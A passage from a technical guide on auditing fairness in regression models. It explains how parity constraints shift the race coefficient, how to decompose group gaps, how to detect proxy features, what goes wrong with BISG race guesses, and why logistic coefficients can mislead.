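The most convenient tool is an R package described in *fairml* (Scutari, 2023). The analyst sets an "unfairness" level between 0 and 1, which limits the share of variation in the predictions that the protected attributes may explain. At 1 the constraint has no effect, so fitting the model at 1 and again at a low level gives both columns of the table. The package can also plot every weight against the level. In an example with survey data on LSD use, the weights are close to zero under a tight constraint and grow until the level reaches about 0.85, where the constraint stops having an effect.

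The race coefficient means something different in the package's main method. Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, first subtract the part of each input that the protected attributes predict. They then penalize only the weights on the protected attributes. In their simulated example, these weights shrink to zero as the constraint tightens while the other weights do not change, so the model appears to have stopped using the protected attributes.

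The two-group example shows why this is misleading. The part of x that race predicts is 0.5A, so the method replaces x with u = x − 0.5A. The original score, x + 0.1A, becomes u + 0.6A, with a race coefficient of 0.6. Full parity reduces this coefficient to zero and leaves the score u. In terms of the original inputs, that score is x − 0.5A, with a race coefficient of −0.5. The models and their decisions are the same in both codings, but the race coefficient goes from 0.6 to 0 when the input is u and from 0.1 to −0.5 when it is x.

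If α is the race coefficient on the adjusted inputs, the coefficient on the original inputs is

γ = α − β(m₁ − m₀)

An auditor should use γ to judge direct use of race, because it measures how the score changes when the recorded race changes and the original inputs stay the same. The coefficient α measures the whole group gap in average score. Scutari acknowledges that the method needs each new person's protected attributes to make a prediction, and recommends the covariance constraint of Zafar and his co-authors when those attributes are unavailable.

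Before interpreting any weights, it is also worth checking that the constraint worked. *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) tests the fairml method on census data with sex as the protected attribute. Tightening the unfairness level from 0.35 to 0.05 left the squared correlation between the predictions and the estimated probability of being female between 0.21 and 0.22. The paper does not explain this result and calls for further investigation.

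Other published examples lack a race coefficient to compare. Schwendinger, Schwendinger and Vana (2022), in *Holistic Generalized Linear Models*, fit a logistic regression for high income to US census data with and without the covariance constraint, but they leave race and sex out of the inputs. They plot accuracy and the selection-rate ratio but do not print the coefficients. With the covariance at zero, the model still predicts high income for everyone else at only about 0.6 times the rate for white men.

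*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) plots the weights of linear and logistic regressions as a fairness constraint tightens. The most visible change is a steady rise in the constant. In its classification experiments, the gap in false negative rates reaches zero when everyone receives a label at least as favorable as the true one. Comparing only the race coefficient before and after mitigation would miss this way of closing a gap.

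### Splitting the gap into four terms

A change in the race coefficient is easier to interpret alongside the gap it is meant to offset. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) provides a way to put the two on the same scale. It defines unfairness as the average squared distance that the groups' predictions would have to move to share a single distribution. If the predictions are normally distributed within each group, unfairness is the variance across groups of the mean prediction plus the variance across groups of the predictions' standard deviation.

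For a linear model, the first of these variances splits into three parts, which makes four terms in total. Write q for the share of people in group 1, d for m₁ − m₀, and s₀ and s₁ for the standard deviations of the score in the two groups. The terms for the two-group example, where q is 0.5 and d is 0.5, are:

| Term | Formula for two groups | Before | After full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | q(1 − q)γ² | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
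| Indirect | q(1 − q)(βd)² | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Interaction | 2q(1 − q)γβd | 0.0250 | −0.1250 |
| Structural | q(1 − q)(s₁ − s₀)² | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.0900 | 0 |

The total falls to zero while the direct term grows 25-fold. The indirect term does not change, because the model gives x the same weight as before and x still differs between the groups. Parity comes entirely from the interaction term, which is negative when the race coefficient and the other inputs push the groups in opposite directions. Reporting only the total would make it look as if the unfairness had been completely removed.

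A partial constraint can reduce direct use of race even when a full constraint increases it. Tierny and colleagues show that the most accurate model that keeps a fraction ε of the original unfairness is a weighted average of the original model and the fair one, with a weight of √ε on the original. In the two-group example, this makes the race coefficient −0.5 + 0.6√ε. As the constraint tightens, the coefficient falls from 0.1 to zero when 69% of the unfairness remains, then turns negative. Once less than 44% remains, the coefficient is larger in magnitude than it was in the original model.

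The structural term covers differences in spread. In the earlier example of two groups with the same average score but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the first three terms sum to zero. If the groups are the same size, the structural term is 0.25, and changing the race coefficient cannot remove it.

Tierny and colleagues developed the decomposition for linear regression. An auditor can apply it to the log-odds score of a logistic regression, but it then describes gaps in scores, not selection rates. Tierny and colleagues tested the decomposition on 20,000 simulated cases and found that each term responded to the source of bias it is meant to measure. Since the split into terms is an algebraic identity, this result mainly confirms that the code is correct.

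They also propose splitting the indirect part into a separate contribution from each input. The sum of these contributions leaves out the products between inputs, which they expect to be small in many cases. With two groups, these products are often large. Suppose two inputs each add 0.25 to the gap in average score, and the groups are of equal size. The separate contributions are 0.25 × 0.25² = 0.0156 each, or 0.031 together, but the true indirect term is 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625, twice as much. For two groups, it is simpler to divide the gap in average score, which is exactly γ plus the sum of βd over the inputs.

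### A fair model with a race coefficient of zero

Tierny and colleagues use the same framework to build a fair model. The model subtracts the group's average from a person's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by the average standard deviation across groups and adds the overall average. Everyone's prediction therefore depends on their standing within their own group, so the model's weights need to be interpreted carefully.

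Written as a formula, the model has no separate term for race. They describe this as setting the coefficient of the protected attribute to zero and eliminating direct bias. But each group has its own constant and its own weights on the other inputs. In the two-group example, the standard deviations are equal, so the weight on x is 1 in both groups, and the scores are

group 0: x + 0.3

group 1: x − 0.2

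The constants differ by −0.5, so this is again the model with a race coefficient of −0.5. Someone with x = 0 scores above zero as a member of group 0 and below zero as a member of group 1. Switching the recorded race would change the decision for about 18% of people. This model therefore uses race directly, under the same definition that applies to any other model.

The method does reduce group gaps on real data. Tierny and colleagues tested it on three datasets, with race or ethnicity as the protected attribute. CRIME covers 1,994 US communities and their rates of violent crime, with groups based on the percentage of Black residents. LAW contains the grades of law students, and GOSSIS contains blood pressure readings from more than 130,000 intensive care patients. The measure of unfairness here is the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions of predictions, which is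 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The conference version by Tierny and colleagues gives these averages over 50 runs:

| Model | CRIME | LAW | GOSSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with race | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Linear regression without race | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Best earlier fair method | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Their fair model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

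The preprint reports improvements over the best earlier method of 43% on CRIME, 13% on LAW and 74% on GOSSIS. The difference on LAW is smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy hardly changed on LAW and GOSSIS. On CRIME, the typical prediction error rose from 0.15 to 0.19, and the share of within-group variation the model explains fell from 46% to 38%.

The second row of the table helps to predict how a parity constraint changes a model's direct use of race. On LAW, removing race eliminates most of the gap, so the original model probably relied heavily on race, and a parity constraint may well reduce that reliance. On CRIME, as in the COMPAS notebook, removing race barely changes the gap, so parity requires a large adjustment for race.

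For CRIME, Tierny and colleagues also plot the weights before and after mitigation, which is the closest published equivalent of the comparison in this section. The race coefficient in the plot goes to zero, while the constants and the other weights split into separate values for each group. To read such a model, an auditor has to combine these values into the effect of switching race for a particular person:

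effect of switching from group 0 to group 1 = (b₁ − b₀) + (β₁ − β₀)x

Here b₀ and b₁ are the groups' constants, and β₀ and β₁ are their weights on x. With several inputs, the last term becomes a sum over all of them. If the weights differ between groups, the effect depends on x and can change sign, so the auditor should calculate it for several typical people.

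## Finding proxies for race when race is not an input

Many models never receive race as an input, so an auditor will often find no race coefficient. The evidence of proxy use is then in the weights on the other features, and the auditor has to work out how much of each weight is due to race.

### Where the weight goes when race is dropped

Suppose that an outcome follows b + βx + γA, but an analyst fits a linear regression on x alone. The weight on x becomes

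β + γ × Cov(x, A) / Var(x)

Here Cov(x, A) is the population covariance of x with race, and Var(x) is the population variance of x. Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if race has no effect of its own or x is uncorrelated with race, and more data does not shrink it.

In the two-group example with equal groups, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the variance is 1 + 0.0625 = 1.0625. Dropping race raises the weight on x from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 0.125 / 1.0625, or about 1.012. The gap in average score falls only from 0.6 to about 0.51. (The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. The approximation is good here because γ is small.)

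*Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) gives an example with a larger shift. Ten invented people earn 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 if they are immigrants. The immigrants average 4 years of education and the natives 6.6. A regression of earnings on education alone gives 602 + 128 × education. The model overstates the value of a year of education, at 128 instead of 100, because education is partly a sign of being a native.

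Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the protected attribute is likely to amplify discrimination, but whether it does depends on what the result is compared with. The average salary gap between natives and immigrants is 760 in the recorded data and 333 under the model without ethnicity. It would be 260 if each year of education added its true 100 to salary. Leaving out ethnicity therefore removes more than half of the recorded gap, but the remaining gap is still 73 more than education accounts for.

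Žliobaitė's remedy is to include the protected attribute in training and then replace its term with a constant, such as γ times the average of A. In the two-group example, this gives the score x + 0.05, which has a gap of exactly 0.5. Removing the omitted-variable term does not produce parity because x still differs between the groups. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) also proposes a method that removes proxy effects, and reports that it keeps more accuracy than banning contentious variables such as ZIP codes.

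Auditors can use the same algebra to test for proxies by refitting the model with race added and checking whether the other weights change. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats a change in a feature's weight as direct evidence that the feature was a proxy for race. In the two-group example, the weight on x changes by only 1.2%, although x accounts for nearly the whole gap. The test therefore detects whether x has absorbed an effect of race, but not whether x produces unequal results for other reasons.

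COMPAS looks similar. In the teaching notebook, the coefficient for Black relative to white defendants was 0.117, and the correlation between priors and being Black was 0.22. If priors were the only other input, dropping race would add about 0.013 to their weight of 0.85. This estimate is rough because age is also related to race, but it suggests that the weight on priors comes almost entirely from their relationship to re-arrest rather than to the missing race columns.

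Penalties on large weights can make the test misleading. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* gives the example of two interchangeable features. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, assigns each feature a weight of 0.5 when both are present and a weight of 1 when only one is. Lasso regression, which penalizes absolute weights, may set either feature's weight to zero. A change in weights after adding a feature can come from the penalty, so auditors should run the test without a penalty if the data allow.

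Another approach is to train a separate classifier to predict race from the inputs. This approach depends less on the form of the audited model, but as *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* points out, good predictions show only that the inputs could replace race, not that the audited model uses them that way.

### A parity constraint gives weight to an irrelevant feature

Now add a feature z that has no effect on the outcome to the two-group example. Its mean is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, and within each group its variance is 1 and it is independent of x. An ordinary race-blind regression gives x a weight of 1.01 and z a weight of 0.02, because z picks up a little of the missing race coefficient. The groups' average scores differ by 0.52.

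A parity constraint changes this a great deal. If a is the weight on x and c is the weight on z, the average scores are equal when

0.5a + c = 0

so c = −a/2 and the score is a(x − 0.5z) plus a constant. Within each group, x − 0.5z has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a covariance of 1 with x. The least-squares choice is therefore a = 1/1.25 = 0.8, which gives

score = 0.8x − 0.4z + 0.3

The constant keeps the overall average score unchanged. A logistic regression under the same constraint may scale the two weights a little differently, but their ratio must be the same.

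The feature z gets a weight of −0.4 only because a high z suggests that a person belongs to group 1. This weight does what the race coefficient did, but less precisely, because z predicts race imperfectly.

Suppose one member of group 0, the group that parity is meant to help, has x = 0.5 and z = 2, and another has x = −0.2 and z = 0. The original model scores them 0.5 and −0.2, so it accepts the first and rejects the second. The race-blind fair model scores them −0.1 and 0.14 and reverses both decisions, although the first person is more likely to have a good outcome and both are in the same group.

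The new score orders about 15% of same-group pairs differently from x. Group 0's selection rate rises from 50% under the original model to 63%, but about 2.5% of the group lose a "yes". Group 1's rate falls from 73% to 63%, but about 3% of the group gain a "yes". The race-aware score x − 0.5A also equalizes the rates, but without changing the order of people within either group.

A flip test finds nothing here because there is no recorded race to change. Comparing weights works much better. Adding the constraint moves the weight on z from 0.02 to −0.4, and the weight is zero in a model that includes race. An auditor should look for features like z, whose weight grows in magnitude under mitigation without improving the prediction of the outcome, and whose new weight counteracts the original gap.

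### Experiments with race-blind mitigation

Lipton and colleagues tested what happens when training uses the protected attribute but the finished model does not receive it. They compared the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues with separate thresholds for each group, which are the most accurate way to reach a given pair of selection rates. They studied sex and marital status, but the mechanism is the same for race.

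The first experiment resembles the example with z. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates, half of them women, and trained on 70% of them. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also had longer hair, but past hiring depended only on experience, with log-odds of −25.5 + 2.5 × years, so a candidate with 10.2 years had an even chance of being hired.

The constrained model nearly equalized the hiring rates by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, although the historical rule gave a candidate with 12 years a 99% chance of being hired. It also hired some long-haired men whose experience would not have earned them the job. The printed recipe for the simulation assigns longer hair to the more experienced group, which contradicts the paper's description and is probably a slip.

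The second experiment used real records from about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's program at a large US university. Faculty had admitted men and women at rates within 1% of each other, so Lipton and colleagues created bias by changing 25% of the admitted women's labels to rejections. They held out half the records for testing and fitted three logistic regressions. The first predicted admission, the second predicted admission under the constraint, and the third predicted sex from the other inputs.

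The third model predicted sex poorly. Its AUC was 0.59, meaning that it ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even this weak signal affected decisions. The constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of 5 women whose other features, such as country of origin and research interests, were more typical of men. Many of the applicants who gained admission were men whose features were more typical of women.

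Five women out of roughly 4,500 test applicants is a small number, and the bias was artificial. At the constrained model's level of accuracy, the selection-rate ratios were also close, at 77.6% for the constraint and 78.3% for thresholds. The larger difference is that the constraint could not raise the ratio any further, while thresholds raised it to about 100% by losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy.

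Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's. The last column shows the percentage that thresholds achieve at the same accuracy as the constrained model.

| Dataset | Protected group | No mitigation | Constraint without the attribute | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | women | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
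| Bank marketing | married | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit default | women | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee attrition | married | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer attrition | married | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

The constraint worsened the ratio on two of the five datasets. On credit default it also cut accuracy from 82% to 74%. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the approximations in the method, which constrains average scores rather than selection rates. The income and credit results therefore partly reflect the limits of one piece of software, and a better optimizer might do better without seeing the protected attribute.

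If the other features reveal race completely, a sufficiently flexible model, such as a neural network, can reconstruct it and apply any rule that a race-aware model could. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that takes race as an input. They also point out that a parity constraint creates a bad incentive, because a developer can improve a race-blind model's results under it by adding features, such as z, that predict race but have nothing to do with the outcome.

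### Defining and measuring proxy use

An auditor needs a way to find features like z among dozens of inputs. Datta and colleagues test any computation inside the model for the two conditions of proxy use, association with race and influence on the output. To measure influence, they replace the computation's result with its value for a randomly drawn person and calculate how often the decision changes. In the example, replacing each person's z this way would change about 21% of the decisions.

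Searching every computation inside a large model is too slow. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition so that software can do the search efficiently for a linear model. Their version has these parts:

- A component is what remains after keeping a fraction, from 0 to 1, of each term in the weighted sum. In the score 0.8x − 0.4z, both −0.4z and 0.2x − 0.4z are components.
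- The association of a component is its squared correlation with the protected attribute.
- The influence of a component is its variance divided by the variance of the whole score.

A model has proxy use if some component's association with race is at least ε and its influence on the output is at least δ, where ε and δ are chosen thresholds. Because a linear regression outputs a number, Yeom and colleagues measure influence by the average squared change in output when the component's value is replaced with a random person's. This average is proportional to the component's variance.

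The calculation for −0.4z is short. The covariance of z with race is 0.25, the variance of z is 1.25 and the variance of A is 0.25, so the association is 0.25² / (1.25 × 0.25) = 0.20. The variance of −0.4z is 0.16 × 1.25 = 0.20 and the variance of the score is 0.80, so the influence is 0.25. Other components give these values:

| Component | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8x − 0.4z (the whole score) | 0 | 1 |
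| 0.8x | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| −0.4z | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2x − 0.4z | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Two components that are associated with race cancel each other out, so the whole score has no association with race and passes a parity test. Conversely, any model whose average scores differ by group has some proxy use, because the whole score counts as a component with an influence of 1. Yeom and colleagues therefore call the absence of proxy use a stricter standard than demographic parity.

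The last row of the table shows why a component can include a fraction of a term. If the auditor sets ε at 0.10, the most influential component of that kind is −0.4z plus a quarter of the x term, rather than −0.4z alone. To find it, the software treats each term as an arrow whose squared length is its variance and whose angle to the race arrow represents correlation. It then searches for the longest combination within a certain angle of the race arrow, once for positive correlation and once for negative.

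This exact search can be hard to solve because it maximizes a squared length. Yeom and colleagues also give a faster version that maximizes an upper limit on the length. If the upper limit is below the threshold, the model has no proxy. If it is above, the model may have one, so the auditor has to calculate the association and influence of the component that the faster search returns, and may also need to run the exact search.

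Some inputs are legitimate despite their association with race. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one such input. They excuse a proxy if it stops being a proxy when the exempt input is removed from it, and if it is not much more strongly associated with race than the exempt input is. In the example, exempting x would excuse the component 0.8x but not −0.4z, which contains no x.

They advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 means a correlation of about 0.22. Priors and being Black have that correlation in the COMPAS data, so a model that relies mainly on priors would be a borderline case at this threshold. The definition also ignores direction, so it flags −0.4z, which raises group 0's scores on average, just as it would flag a feature that lowers them. The auditor has to check the weight's sign to see which group the component favors.

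The method was built for linear regression, but it can be extended to the log-odds score of a logistic regression because that score is also a weighted sum. Influence then measures changes in the score rather than in decisions, and a component with a large variance may change few decisions if most people's scores are far from the threshold. Reporting the share of decisions that change, as in the original definition, avoids this problem.

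### Proxies in two law-enforcement datasets

Yeom and colleagues first searched for proxies in the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to rate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model, so they fitted a linear regression to its scores for 290,085 Black and white people, using the model's eight inputs. The regression explained about 80% of the variation in the scores, so the results may miss proxy use in the remaining 20%.

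They found only weak proxies. Among components with an association of at least 0.01, the largest influence was 0.88, but it fell to 0.11 when the threshold was raised to 0.03 and to almost nothing at 0.07. Gang membership was the input most associated with race, and when they exempted it, every remaining proxy had an association below 0.033. They consider gang membership a plausible cause of involvement in violence, which would support the exemption, but the search does not test how police decide whom to record as a gang member.

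The second dataset, CRIME, contains records of violent crime in US communities, which Tierny and colleagues also used. Yeom and colleagues removed the variables that directly measure race and fitted a linear regression to the 90 remaining inputs with complete data. Their protected attribute was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. Its association was 0.48 with recorded violent crime and 0.65 with the model's predictions, so the race-blind model's predictions tracked racial composition more closely than the crime figures did.

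The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with racial composition, but a combination of 58 inputs reached at least 0.85. This combination had an influence of 0.34, meaning that its variance was 0.34 times that of the full prediction. An audit that checked inputs one at a time would have missed it. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. Other inputs cancel most of that component, so individual weights are a poor guide to what the model does. Exempting any one input made little difference because the others could take its place.

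Tools that rate single features are still useful for a first check. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes one that measures each feature's "proxy capacity" by the same criterion, whatever the feature's type and even when the protected group is rare. The paper describes the current choice as either dropping a suspect feature and losing accuracy or keeping it and accepting some regulatory risk.

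### Who gains and who loses when the model has to guess

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that the most accurate race-blind classifier under a parity constraint adjusts each person's threshold by a weighted sum of their probabilities of belonging to each group. The adjustment therefore depends on a guess about the person's race. The result covers limits on both the difference and the ratio of selection rates, and it allows for several protected attributes at once.

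For demographic parity with two equal groups and equal costs for both kinds of error, the threshold on a person's probability is

1/2 + λ(4g − 2)

where g is the probability, given the features, that the person is in group 1, and λ is the number that achieves parity. If race is known, g is 0 or 1, which gives the separate group thresholds described earlier. If the features reveal nothing about a person's race, g is 0.5 and the threshold stays at 1/2.

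In the example with z, the log-odds of being in group 1 are 0.5x + z − 0.625. Based on x and z alone, the group 0 member with x = 0.5 and z = 2 has an 84% chance of being in group 1. The best race-blind rule would raise this person's threshold, and the linear score 0.8x − 0.4z penalizes them more crudely through its z term.

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, call such people "masked" candidates and examine how they affect each group. When the classifier can use the protected attribute, parity never lowers the selection rate of the group that initially had the lower rate, and never raises the other group's rate. When the classifier can't use the attribute, parity may lower both groups' rates or raise both.

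Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in group 1 and 20 of the 100 in group 0 have feature pattern P. Each person with pattern P has a 55% chance of repaying a loan. Everyone else has pattern Q and a 10% chance. Without a constraint, the lender accepts everyone with pattern P, which is 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0.

A race-blind lender must treat people with the same pattern alike, so it can equalize the groups' acceptance rates only by accepting the same share of P and Q. Accepting all 80 people with pattern P instead of rejecting them adds 80 × 0.10 = 8 expected correct decisions, but accepting the 120 with pattern Q loses 120 × 0.80 = 96. So the most accurate fair rule available to this lender rejects everybody, and group 0's acceptance rate falls from 20% to zero. A lender that could see race would accept 20 people with pattern P from each group, which would keep group 0's rate at 20%.

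If the chances of repaying were 90% and 45%, rejecting P would lose 64 correct decisions and accepting Q would lose only 12, so the lender would accept everybody and both groups would gain. Yang and colleagues give general conditions for these outcomes. Both groups' acceptance rates fall when the changes that lose the fewest correct decisions are all rejections of people who look like members of the higher-rate group. Both rates rise when those changes are all acceptances of people who look like members of the lower-rate group. Otherwise, rejections and acceptances can occur together, and tightening the constraint may even reverse its effect on a group.

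Higher selection rates can also do harm. Yang and colleagues prove that when the classifier uses the protected attribute, the share of accepted people who are qualified falls or stays the same in the lower-rate group. In lending, a fall can lead to more defaults and damaged credit records. Without the attribute, the share can rise or fall in either group.

These results apply to the best possible rule with unlimited data. A logistic regression under a covariance constraint will usually differ from that rule, so an auditor can't use the theory to predict exactly who will lose. The theory is still a reason to report each group's selection rate before and after mitigation, since a smaller gap may come from rejecting more people in both groups.

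### When the developer or the auditor also lacks race

Every calculation so far has used recorded race for training, the audit, or both. In the United States, creditors generally may not collect race for loans other than mortgages, so developers and auditors often have to guess it, which introduces further errors.

In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) fit a fair logistic regression without race data. Their software looks for hidden clusters in selected inputs and treats each person's probability of belonging to a cluster as their probability of belonging to a group. It subtracts the part of each input that these probabilities predict, then penalizes any remaining link between the clusters and the model's predictions.

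The clusters match the real groups only loosely, with an AUC of 0.62 for race in the COMPAS data and 0.70 for sex in a census dataset on income. On the census data, accuracy fell from 85.6% without mitigation to 83.7% with it, and the reported parity gap fell from 0.089 to 0.058. That is a reduction of only about a third, though Lin and Booth describe the remaining gap as near zero. They also measure parity for their own method as a distance between the guessed groups, so the 0.058 figure may not describe the gap between men and women.

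In their simulations, strengthening such a penalty raised the error rate from about 10% to 30% when the input that best predicted the outcome also revealed group membership. When the best predictor was unrelated to the group, the error rate stayed between 18% and 25%.

A classifier can have equal acceptance rates across guessed groups but unequal rates across the real ones. Suppose that two groups have 100 members each, and the guess is right for 70 members of each group. A classifier could accept 50 of the 100 people guessed to be in group 1, all of whom are really in group 1, and 50 of the 100 guessed to be in group 0, of whom 30 are really in group 1. In this extreme case, both guessed groups have acceptance rates of 50%, while the real rates are 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with its own counterexamples that fairness toward a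 guessed attribute does not in general imply fairness toward the true one, but notes that earlier studies mostly found that the two go together, either in practice or under suitable assumptions.

Auditors who guess race usually rely on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a person's surname with the place where they live. For two groups, the calculation is

P(Black | name, place) = P(Black | name) × P(place | Black) / [the same product for Black + the same product for white]

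If 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighborhood contains 0.3% of a state's Black residents and 0.1% of its white residents, the probability that a person with that surname in that neighborhood is Black is 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.0006), or 67%. The method assumes that surname and neighborhood are independent within each racial group, which fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

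Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that when an auditor puts proxy race labels into a regression as if they were true, each group's coefficient becomes a weighted average of the true group effects. If 80% of the people labeled Black are Black and 10% of those labeled white are Black, a true difference of 1 between the two groups appears as 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, even though most of the labels are correct.

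Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to average car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes. They found that errors in the race labels varied with an area's racial composition and wealth and remained correlated with prices after the regression controlled for other factors, so the estimated disparity could be too small or too large. Earlier studies of mortgages mostly found that the estimates were too large, while one study of loan approvals found that they were too small.

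The direction of the error is therefore hard to know in advance, and an auditor should not treat a race coefficient estimated from BISG labels as if it came from recorded race. If the auditor can get self-reported race for even a sample of applicants, comparing it with the BISG labels will show how the labels mix up the groups and whether the errors are related to the outcome.

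## When the coefficients mislead

The coefficients in a deployed logistic regression are its decision rule, so a race coefficient of 0.4 directly describes how the model scores people. An auditor can misread that coefficient by comparing it with one from another model or by treating it as evidence about the people in the data. The model's reliance on race can then look larger or smaller than it is, or even seem to favor the wrong group.

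### Coefficients change size when other inputs come and go

In a linear regression, adding an input that is unrelated to race leaves the race coefficient roughly where it was. In a logistic regression, the coefficient usually grows. Suppose half the people in each racial group have a job, and these are their chances of repaying a loan:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
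| No job | 10% | 50% | 9 | 40 points |
| Job | 50% | 90% | 9 | 40 points |
| Everyone | 30% | 70% | 5.4 | 40 points |

The race coefficient falls from ln 9 (2.20) to ln 5.4 (1.69) when the model is refitted without employment, even though employment is equally common in both racial groups. This happens because odds ratios are non-collapsible, meaning that the odds ratio for a whole population can be smaller than the odds ratio in every part of it.

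Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, explains the effect through a hidden propensity, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus everything the model leaves out. Logistic regression cannot observe how much the left-out part varies, so it fixes that variance at 3.29. If the true variance is larger, every coefficient shrinks to fit the fixed scale. A common approximation is

coefficient without the omitted inputs ≈ β / √(1 + 0.35σ²)

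where σ² is the variance of the omitted part of the score, and the omitted inputs are unrelated to the remaining ones. With σ² = 4, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.5 / √2.4, or about 0.32. Mood's own formula has 0.30 in place of 0.35 and gives 0.34. In Mood's simulations with a true coefficient of 1 and the same σ², the average estimate was 0.61, so both formulas slightly understate the shrinkage.

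Leaving out unrelated inputs can make reliance on race look smaller, but it cannot create a race coefficient or reverse its sign. This affects before-and-after comparisons if the mitigation also removed some inputs. It also affects the proxy test of adding race to a model and checking how the other weights change. If the race coefficient is 2 and the groups are equal in size, race adds a variance of 1 to the score, and adding race to the model raises the weights of even unrelated inputs by about 16%. When all the weights move by a similar percentage, this rescaling is the likely cause.

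One remedy is to compare ratios of coefficients, because the shrinkage multiplies every weight by about the same factor. Dividing the compensation formula γ = −β(m₁ − m₀) by β shows that parity requires γ/β = −(m₁ − m₀) at any scale. In the two-group example, that ratio is −0.5 whether the weights are 1 and −0.5 or 0.6 and −0.3. If the constant shrinks by the same factor, the two models make identical decisions at a threshold of 0.5, even though one race coefficient is 40% smaller.

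The other remedy is the average marginal effect. For a continuous input, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) defines it as the average slope of the probability over everyone in the data. For race, the auditor calculates each person's probability with A = 1 and with A = 0, then averages the differences. In the employment table, the effect is 40 points whether or not the model includes employment. In the two-group example, it is 2.1 points before mitigation and −10.6 points after full parity.

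Mood found that adding an input that strongly predicted the outcome but was unrelated to the original input raised the original input's coefficient from 0.63 to 1.00, while its average marginal effect stayed at 14 percentage points. The effect for a person with average inputs rose from 16 to 25 points in the same data, and fell from 7.6 to 4.4 points in another dataset where only 14% of people had the outcome. Probabilities for a few typical people are still useful, but an auditor comparing models should report the average marginal effect alongside them.

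Buis (2015) replied to Mood in *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*. Rescaling is indeed a minor problem for an auditor who reads a single deployed model, because the auditor doesn't have to estimate anything and rescaling doesn't change the ratios between the model's coefficients.

Comparing separate models for each racial group is riskier. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) repeats sociologist Paul Allison's 1999 warning that if outcomes are harder to predict in one group, all of that group's coefficients shrink. Suppose a prior offense has a true weight of 0.27 in both groups, but the omitted part of the score has a variance of 4 in one group and zero in the other. Separate regressions would give weights of 0.17 and 0.27, which would look like a racial difference in how strongly prior offenses predict the outcome. Allison's test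 for real differences assumes that at least one coefficient is truly equal across the groups, which Mood warns may be hard to justify.

### When race and a proxy are hard to separate

If race and another input are collinear, meaning that they nearly coincide, the data contain little information about how to divide weight between them. For example, if a neighborhood indicator matches race for 95% of 5,000 people in two equal racial groups, the regression has to separate the effects of race and neighborhood almost entirely using the other 250 people.

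The variance inflation factor measures how much precision the race coefficient loses:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in the race indicator that the other inputs explain in a linear regression. The correlation between race and neighborhood is 0.9, so R² is 0.81 and the VIF is 5.3. This multiplies the standard error of the race coefficient by the square root of the VIF. If outcome probabilities are near 50%, the standard error rises from 0.06 to 0.13.

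When race and neighborhood are strongly correlated, a race coefficient of 0.2 might have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.45. Because the interval includes zero, an auditor might conclude that race has no effect on the outcome once neighborhood is known, but another sample might give 0.4 for race and −0.2 for neighborhood. The sum of the two weights is much more stable, with a standard error of about 0.06. When the variance inflation factor (VIF) is high, it is better to report the combined contribution of race and its close proxies, and to bootstrap their weights together. Deleting the proxy makes the race coefficient look precise, but only because the coefficient now includes the proxy's effect.

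In the COMPAS data, prior offenses are too weakly correlated with race to cause this problem. Their correlation with being Black is 0.22, which gives a variance inflation factor (VIF) of only 1.05. ZIP codes in a segregated city could have a much higher VIF.

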